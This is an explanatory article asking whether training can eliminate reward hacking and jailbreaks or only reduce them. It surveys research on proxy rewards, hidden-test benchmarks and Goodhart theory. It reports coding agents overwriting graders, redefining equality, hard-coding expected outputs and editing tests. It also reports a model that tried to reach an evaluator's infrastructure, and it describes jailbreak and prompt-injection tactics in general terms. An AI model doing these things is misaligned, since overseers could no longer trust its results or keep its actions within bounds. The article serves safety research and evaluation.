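# Can training eliminate reward hacking and jailbreaks, or only reduce them?

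## What are specification gaming, reward hacking and jailbreaks?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking is specification gaming that earns a high training or test score without achieving the result the score is meant to measure. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train against all three. The question for each new training method is whether it removed a kind of failure, made it rarer, or pushed it into a form that nobody was checking for.

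### How a score shapes behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make behaviour from high-scoring attempts more likely and behaviour from low-scoring attempts less likely. Over many rounds, this changes the model's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation.

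Suppose a coding model receives a program with a bug and makes eight attempts at repairing it. The grader runs some tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Three attempts pass, so the average is 3/8. One common type of algorithm compares each attempt with that average: it pushes up the probability of every step in the three passing attempts, in proportion to 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, and pushes down the steps in the other five, in proportion to 3/8. Now suppose that two of the passing attempts repaired the bug and the third made the program recognise the tests and print what they check for. All three get the same push, because the algorithm receives only a number for each attempt. If the trick passes every time and honest repair passes half the time, the trick gains ground with every round. (The model does have to try the trick at least once. Training of this kind can't reinforce a behaviour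 that never occurs.)

### Why the score is a proxy

Developers would like to train a model on the intended reward, the score they would give if they could judge perfectly whether the model had done the task as wanted. Nobody can compute that score millions of times, so training uses a proxy reward, something measurable that usually correlates with the intended reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists some standard proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing unit tests for working code.

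Unit tests are small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected one. They are easy to run but cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. They can also be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, describes training tasks built from real changes to public code whose tests checked something unrelated to the written task or had a typo in the expected output. A correct solution fails such tests. User ratings have a different weakness, since people can rate only what they notice and may prefer a confident answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't.

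A learned reward model is a second model trained to predict human judgments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how one works. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to the choices so far, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise that reward. About 900 bits of feedback were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The person spent less than an hour giving that feedback, while the agent had about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the reward function scored nearly all of the agent's behaviour by estimating what the person would have liked. These estimates can be very inaccurate. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), language models trained on human feedback frequently produced text that the learned reward function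 scored very highly but human raters scored badly.

*The Verification Horizon* presents the choice of grader as a trade-off. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. AI judges capture more of it, but a model that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are good at judging what the user wanted and hard to fool, but they cannot review at the scale of a training run.

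### What counts as gaming

The idea of reward hacking is older than language models. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named it as one of five practical research problems and illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for the amount of bleach it uses, because offices that use more bleach are usually cleaner, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

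Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples from real systems and compared them to a student who gets good marks by copying another's homework but learns nothing. They also describe a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another case, the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion with the help of a move that no expert expected. Both systems scored well in surprising ways. Only the designers' intent makes the first a failure and the second a success, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

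Many researchers use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does too, but notes that some people reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the loose usage hides a real difference. A model can exploit a flawed training reward without cheating on any stated task, for example by learning to flatter. It can also cheat on a user's task even if no flawed reward taught it to, perhaps because sound training made it very persistent. The difference matters because repairing the graders used in training would do little about cheating that has another cause.

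### From the boat to the coding agent

The best-known early case is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get nothing directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that points would be a good enough measure of racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

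In the backflip project, a person did the grading and could be misled by what they saw. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object moved its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which fixed this problem but did not help with other tasks where a wrong result looks right on camera.

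Today's standard cases come from coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run programs. An agent may tamper with the tests, for example by deleting the failing ones instead of fixing the bug. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) starts from this example. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes more elaborate versions in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On a programming-contest task, OpenAI's model o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reports success, then submitted a trivial program. On another task, it redefined equality so that comparing its output with the correct answer always returned true.

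The other standard case is hard-coding, where the agent leaves the tests alone and writes the expected outputs into its program. If the tests check that a function returns 12 for one input and 30 for another, the program contains those two answers and no method for computing others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this behavior. The researchers gave agents hard programming problems and an editable file containing most of the test cases, but held back up to ten others. Hard-coded answers tend to fail the hidden cases. Heuristics, such as returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right, are harder to catch, and a few also passed the hidden tests. The boundary of reward hacking is unclear here, and Gabor and colleagues counted heuristics as undesirable but did not call them reward hacking.

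The boat agent had no notion of what a race is, so it could not have recognised its circling as a cheat. It found the lagoon by chance, and the points it scored there reinforced the circling. Recent models, by contrast, often reason in writing about how the grader works before they exploit it. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". On one task, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat", but this result is rough because each wording was run only twenty times.

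Reinforcement learning itself seems to be part of the explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In settings built for the study, the later model gamed its specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Greater ability also matters. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that many of these hacks were too difficult for any model before 2024. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that models wrote more about graders after training, but could not tell whether the models thought about graders more or only wrote down more of their thoughts.

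### Jailbreaks

In safety training, developers usually collect examples of requests that a model should refuse, such as how to make a weapon, and train it to refuse them while still answering ordinary questions. The model learns a general tendency to refuse, but this tendency has gaps. Users can exploit these gaps by putting the request in a story, splitting it into parts that look harmless, or writing it in a cipher. Programs can also search for gaps automatically by generating variants of a prompt and keeping the ones that come closest to working.

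Jailbreaking differs from reward hacking mainly in how exploits are found. In reward hacking, the model makes varied attempts during training, the score selects among them, and any exploit that scores well becomes part of the policy. In jailbreaking, the policy stays fixed while a person or program varies the input until a prompt gets past the model's safeguards. Developers therefore have much more control over reward hacking, at least in principle, because they can read the attempts, fix the grader and restart training. Once a model is public, they can't stop attackers from trying to jailbreak it, and one working prompt can spread to thousands of people.

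Coding agents make this distinction somewhat less clear, since an agent that reads through the test files for a weakness is searching within a single attempt. But even that agent receives no reward during an outside evaluation. METR treats cheating on its tests as evidence of a habit the model learned in training, where cheating was rewarded.

### Elimination, reduction and displacement

The teacher in the homework example might start comparing answers and marking down identical ones. Some students may then stop copying. This is reduction, where the failure still occurs but happens less often or takes more effort. Other students may keep copying but change the wording. This is displacement, where a different and often less visible form of the failure replaces the known one. The teacher could instead stop giving marks for homework and question each student in person on fresh problems. Copied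 homework would then earn nothing, however well a student disguised it. This is elimination, and it applies only to a stated class of failure (marks from copied homework) under stated conditions (the teacher keeps to the new rule), so students may still find a way to cheat in the interview.

If a teacher checks for copying only by counting identical answers, the count falls whether students start doing their own work or start paraphrasing each other. Developers have the same problem whenever their evidence of success is that a detector flags less cheating than before.

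As models improve, they can also become open to new reward hacks and jailbreaks. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a slightly wrong specification can be harmless with a weak learning algorithm, which never finds the intricate solution that exploits it, but harmful with a strong one. The same grader may therefore be good enough for last year's model but not for this year's. Similarly, a model that cannot read a cipher is safe from requests written in it, but loses that protection when it learns to read it.

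If a developer closes the highest-scoring shortcut, training reinforces the next-best behaviour the model tries, which may be another shortcut. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen Team removed later changes from the code histories in its training tasks, because those could reveal the answer, and cut network access where a task did not need it. Most of the suspect behaviours that remained were associated with lower success rates. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation scripts, for instance, solved 41% of tasks, against a baseline of 60%. But attempts that retrieved an existing solution solved 72%. The correlation is weak, and easier tasks may account for some of it. Still, further training would be expected to strengthen this kind of behaviour. The Qwen Team concludes from engineering experience, not from a proof, that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model grows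 more capable.

The next-best behaviour can also be honest work, if the model is capable of it. Gabor and colleagues found far more hard-coding on nine problems with faulty or overly narrow tests, some of which an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. They also saw less reward hacking in successive Anthropic reasoning models, but did not rule out that better models have less need to cheat on a fixed set of problems and may now be cheating on harder tasks instead.

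## What would a technique have to show to count as eliminating a class of failure?

Whether a technique has eliminated a failure depends first on how its developers define the failure. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, an agent tries to fix real bugs in open-source software, and unit tests are run on the result. In 2025 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its logs of five models working on 498 of these tasks. All five had edited test files at least once, for instance to skip a failing test. The edits never worked, because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading. But OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by fitting its code to the tests without properly fixing the bug. In one of them, it disabled a failing check inside the program.

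Restoring the files eliminated the class "raises its score by editing the test files". Agents still edit the tests, but doing so can't raise their scores. Restoring the files did not eliminate the wider class "passes without solving the task". A developer could truthfully announce that test editing no longer works, and a careless reader could wrongly conclude that a pass now means the bug is fixed.

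Developers should therefore define the class before they build the fix. Otherwise, they can shrink it to whatever the fix happened to catch. The definition also has to settle unclear cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts safety failures in three ways: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other failures to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish. Widening the definition can raise the failure rate but not lower it, so a developer who chooses a definition after seeing the data could pick the narrowest one to report a lower rate.

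A class should also be wide enough to include exploits that nobody has seen yet. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares chasing individual exploits to whack-a-mole. It sorts reward hacks by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the weaknesses of a judge, or the tests and tools around the task.

### Measuring the result

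Many training methods rely on a monitor, a program or model that reads a model's work and flags suspected cheating. Training against a monitor can teach the model to hide its cheating better, so fewer flags may not mean less cheating. Developers therefore need to measure success by whether the model did the task as intended, not by the monitor they trained with.

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, measured how much monitors miss. They gave six language models about 5,000 pieces of work and asked them to tell cheating from honest work. The best models were right about 93% of the time. But the four strongest models with full results did worse on two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps, as coding agents do. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, and the share of cheating they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower.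 The datasets differ in several ways, so tool use may not be the cause.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Planting loopholes is one way to get ground truth. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text games such as Wordle together with a small file system. They hid the solution in a file or put a bug in the game's code, and a program recorded whether the model read the file or used the bug. No judge has to interpret the model's behaviour, although a model might open the file out of curiosity. The program detects only hacks that use the planted loopholes, a limit that *Hack-Verifiable Terminal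 Bench* (2026) acknowledges for its own version of the method.

Hidden tests have a similar limit, since a heuristic can pass them too if the test cases are badly distributed, as Gabor and colleagues found. Evaluators also need a record of the whole run. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314 of them. The agents did legitimate work before they cheated, so neither a scan of the starting files nor a check of the final answer would have been enough.

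Cheating can also distort the evaluations that developers use to compare a model before and after a fix. CAISI defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. If a model solves tasks in an unintended way, its score may not predict how well it will do outside the test. For example, when GPT-5 solved three computer-security puzzles by finding the answers online, its score no longer measured skill at breaking into systems. Cheating also makes comparisons between models unfair, because a model that does the task as intended scores lower than one that uses a loophole. A technique that stops a model from cheating can therefore seem to make it less capable.

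### Searching for surviving failures

A fix has to work on members of the class that developers did not use to build it. In the planted games, GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution file but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs. A test that checked only whether the model read the file would have found no hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that penalizing detected hacking while training a model on number puzzles reduced but did not eliminate its hacking on unfamiliar programming problems. As the researchers increased the penalty, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

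The result also has to hold under longer training, in stronger models and on harder tasks, since each of these can lead to new exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an exploit rate of 0.6% in DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% in R1-Zero, a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this as suggestive evidence from a single model family. When Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models hacked more often. Models that played ten games in a row often needed several to discover the hidden answer, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A test that stopped after one game would have missed much of the problem.

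Testers who know how the defence works must then try to defeat it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that a resourceful attacker will optimise against the defence, so tests that leave this out overestimate security. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against fixed injections and against adaptive attacks, which revised the injection after observing the outcome. Some of the defences that did best against the fixed injections failed up to 50% of the time against the adaptive attacks.

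Developers also have to check that the failure does not reappear in other settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training on bad examples. It tested three remedies: diluting the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour was allowed. All three could look successful in standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data or, for the third remedy, the instruction used in training.

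A technique must also preserve useful performance. A model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. In *Countdown-Code*, four remedies each pushed hacking below 20%, but only two, penalties and filtering bad examples out of the initial training data, preserved legitimate performance. Performance after a fix should be compared with honest performance before it, since cheating may have inflated the old score. Roth and colleagues measure honest performance as the share of games a model wins among those in which it did not hack. Evaluators face a related problem when they close loopholes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) warns that overly strict rules can stop a model from using legitimate methods and so lead evaluators to underestimate its ability.

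Testing cannot cover inputs that nobody tried, so a claim of elimination also needs an argument for why the failure cannot occur or cannot be rewarded. On SWE-bench, the scoring system restores the test files after the agent has finished, so the agent's edits to them cannot affect the score. This argument also shows what would break it, such as a way to influence something else that the grader uses. CAISI saw o3 try, unsuccessfully, to make the tests import a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, for example. Even a valid proof may cover very little. The proofs for some jailbreak defences apply only to inputs within a set distance of a given prompt.

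### What zero failures can prove

If a model shows no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, provided n is larger than about 30. This is because a model that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of showing no failures. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in 1,000 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

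The true rate may be far below the bound, but the bound is high when the sample is small. GPT-5.4's 0% on hidden solutions comes from at most 65 runs (13 games with five runs each), which is consistent with a true rate of about 4.5%. Missed failures raise the bound further. If a monitor catches only half of all cheating, zero flags in 1,000 runs are consistent with a rate of 0.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for calculating the bound when no patient in a trial suffered a side effect, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

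Some failures are possible but too rare to find by sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate a probability, so its possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The researchers steered a search towards branches that seemed likely to become harmful and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones they found. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, since any branches they missed could only increase it. In one experiment with a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of about 5%, while the search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026)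 instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results to estimate the original model's rate.

Training can lower the probability of a failure, but according to Nazeri and colleagues that probability is rarely exactly zero. A guarantee that the failure never happens will therefore usually have to come from something outside the model, such as the step that restores the test files.

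The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Repeated runs on one task aren't independent, because they share its loopholes. CAISI found that several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A thousand runs spread over ten tasks are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand runs on different tasks.

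Training breaks the assumption more seriously, because it searches for the gap. If a coding agent finds a flaw in its grader once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the flaw 99% of the time. A training run of ten million attempts would hit it about 100 times even if the agent learned nothing, and every hit that scores well makes the next one more likely. The exploit can become the agent's usual method, so the clean test is weak evidence about the agent that comes out of training. Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation drives models into a grader's blind spots because high scores take less effort there. An attacker who keeps changing a prompt until it works is searching in a similar way.

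### Is elimination the right goal?

Large reductions may be enough for safety. Commercial aviation has not eliminated crashes, but *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and people are willing to fly without a guarantee that they will land safely. The same essay warns that aviation took decades to reach that rate. AI developers have less time, and they cannot track a single outcome such as a safe landing.

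Developers can also combine imperfect safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of failures would together miss one in a million if their misses were independent, but still 1% if they all missed the same failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem of shared failures for AI safety techniques.

A small residual failure rate matters more when there are more attempts or when each failure does more harm. The forum post *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. A coding assistant that hard-codes an answer once in 10,000 tasks probably fits this description if users review the code and can undo the damage. Requiring elimination in that case would be a poor use of effort. The developer still needs to know that the true rate is that low, so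 most of the same tests apply, but doesn't need an argument that the failure is impossible.

Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough attempts. If a jailbreak prompt works once in 10,000 tries, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough. Heavy ordinary use has a similar effect without any attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can warn a developer about the risks of ordinary growth in use, but they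 assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and an adaptive attacker's queries need not.

A residual failure rate is even less acceptable when the potential harm is severe, since a single failure may be catastrophic. In one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

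## Does theory rule out a reward that cannot be gamed?

The most thorough way to eliminate reward hacking would be to train on a reward that no behaviour can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a reward exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward but lower the average intended reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and training that raises the average proxy reward can never lower the average intended reward.

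Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for the other rooms. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the intended reward falls from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable.

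Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and still nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. To get more proxy reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most it can skip in exchange is the kitchen, which is worth the same as one of them. A proxy can also leave out differences in value. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy gives 1 for each, no reversal is possible, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, however, cleaning the attic and bedroom gets more proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but less intended reward (2.5 against 3).

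### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is no longer safe once the robot can act at random, as language models do when they sample their output. Suppose again that the owner values each room at 1. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets a proxy reward of 0 and an intended reward of 1. If it instead tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic or nothing, it averages 0.5 on both, so the switch raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended one.

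Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can use any stochastic policy, only two kinds of reward pair are unhackable. Either one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same amount, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. A trivial proxy teaches the agent nothing. An equivalent one has to contain everything about the intended reward that affects the ranking. (Some changes to a reward do preserve the ranking, such as the bonuses added in potential-based shaping.)

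The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all combinations of state and action, of the combination's reward multiplied by the expected number of times the policy visits it (with later visits usually counting for less). Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a slope that rises in one fixed direction. An agent that takes every action with some positive probability can adjust those probabilities slightly to move a short distance in any direction open to it. If the proxy rises to the north and the intended reward to the north-east, a small step west-north-west goes up on the proxy and down on the intended reward. Such a step always exists unless the two slopes rise in the same direction, in which case the rewards rank all policies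 identically.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't rule out gaming, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction. The theorem does not strictly cover the policies that one neural network can learn, because a network cannot represent every possible policy. But similar reasoning applies to the network's parameters. Unless the gradients of the two rewards point the same way, some small change to the parameters raises one reward and lowers the other.

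With a finite list of policies, small steps are no longer available, and Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the intended reward. They start with the intended reward and change it gradually until two policies that it ranked differently come out equal. The new reward no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it doesn't reverse any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so every nontrivial proxy either agrees with the intended reward or reverses it.

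A finite environment has a finite list of fixed plans, so the result covers the robot that never acts at random. But it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and a developer who cannot write down the intended reward may have no way to find it. Guarantees are easier to prove for very short lists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. This protects against ending up worse than the reference policy, but the proof does not cover any other comparison.

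*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan inside a learned simulation of their environment. Even with a perfect reward, an error in the simulation can make a worse policy look better, and on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. In this setting, limiting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that such reversals can be avoided. The paper gives a weaker positive result, that if the developer tolerates reversals below a chosen size, there is a planning horizon within which no larger ones occur.

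Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any reversal, even one that is small, harmless or unlikely to be found by training. For example, if a dishwashing robot could solve climate change but would earn little proxy reward for doing so, the proxy is hackable, even though the robot's failure to solve climate change is not a concern.

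### How much gaming does optimisation produce?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the intended reward changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the intended reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimised language models against those proxies.

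They measured how far each language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's outputs. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain R in intended reward followed these curves:

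- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how useful the proxy is at first and β how quickly its errors take over. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxy models and more training data gave better results. They were surprised that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate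 reward model.

All of these proxies were imperfect, but optimising them improved the model at first. A developer who stopped when the intended reward peaked would keep the gain. Finding that peak needs an independent measure of the intended reward, but it can need far fewer judgments than training does.

The decline is not inevitable either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" for best-of-n and related methods. The theorem shows that the intended reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. This allows the reward to rise and then fall, but also to improve steadily.

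*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. It considers a model that may move at most K nats from its starting point, using a proxy built from M comparisons between responses, and proves that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Moving much further than log M nats therefore brings no more benefit from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

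The proof assumes that the quality of each response is drawn independently from a normal distribution, so learning about one response gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models do generalise between responses, but the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the intended reward.

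### When staying close to the starting model fails

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the original model, to keep the model near behaviour on which the proxy is accurate. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked about as well as stopping training early, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Whether such a penalty can work at all depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes.

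If the proxy equals the intended reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score always increases the intended reward on average. When their variances are equal, the intended reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. The declines that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from a different kind of error.

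Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t in the starting model's output is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs. Consider a new policy that produces such an output once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by about 100 or more, since 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0001 × log(10⁸), or 0.002 nats. A policy that produces errors above 100 million once in a million attempts gets the same increase with a KL divergence of about 0.00002 nats. A policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by producing larger errors less often, while its intended reward barely changes.

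This fails when the errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same manoeuvre requires roughly one nat for each point of reward, however far into the tail the policy goes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty can raise the intended reward without bound if the errors are independent of that reward and the reward itself has a light tail and no upper limit.

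Their result for heavy tails shows that bad policies with a low penalty exist, but not that training will find them. They also tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text that one of these models overrated found little worth exploiting. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a penalty of about 13 nats. A bounded reward rules out this kind of failure, but it can still be gamed. For example, a grader that gives 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing cannot produce extremely high scores, but it can still give a 1 to hard-coded answers.

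Kwa and colleagues' positive results assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal, which they doubted holds in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and formally analyses when optimising a proxy helps. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the pattern in this research is that optimisation remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

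Replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence can also help, because Rényi divergence penalizes making very rare outputs common more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, with this penalty, the proxy reward cannot grow without limit at a fixed distance. The proof covers a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but not power laws such as 1/t².

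### A lower bound on the intended reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how developers choose one. A traffic planner might reward average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The definition therefore requires only that the proxy and the intended reward have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions of some base policy, such as ordinary driving. In the paper, reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the intended reward lower than under the base policy. This happened in the paper's traffic simulation, where the trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars queuing on the ramps waited indefinitely.

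Their theorem gives a lower bound on the intended reward of any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does:

gain in intended reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. The bound holds because the proxy has one part that follows the intended reward and another that is uncorrelated with it. The uncorrelated part can contribute at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the proxy's gain, so any gain beyond that must come from an increase in the intended reward.

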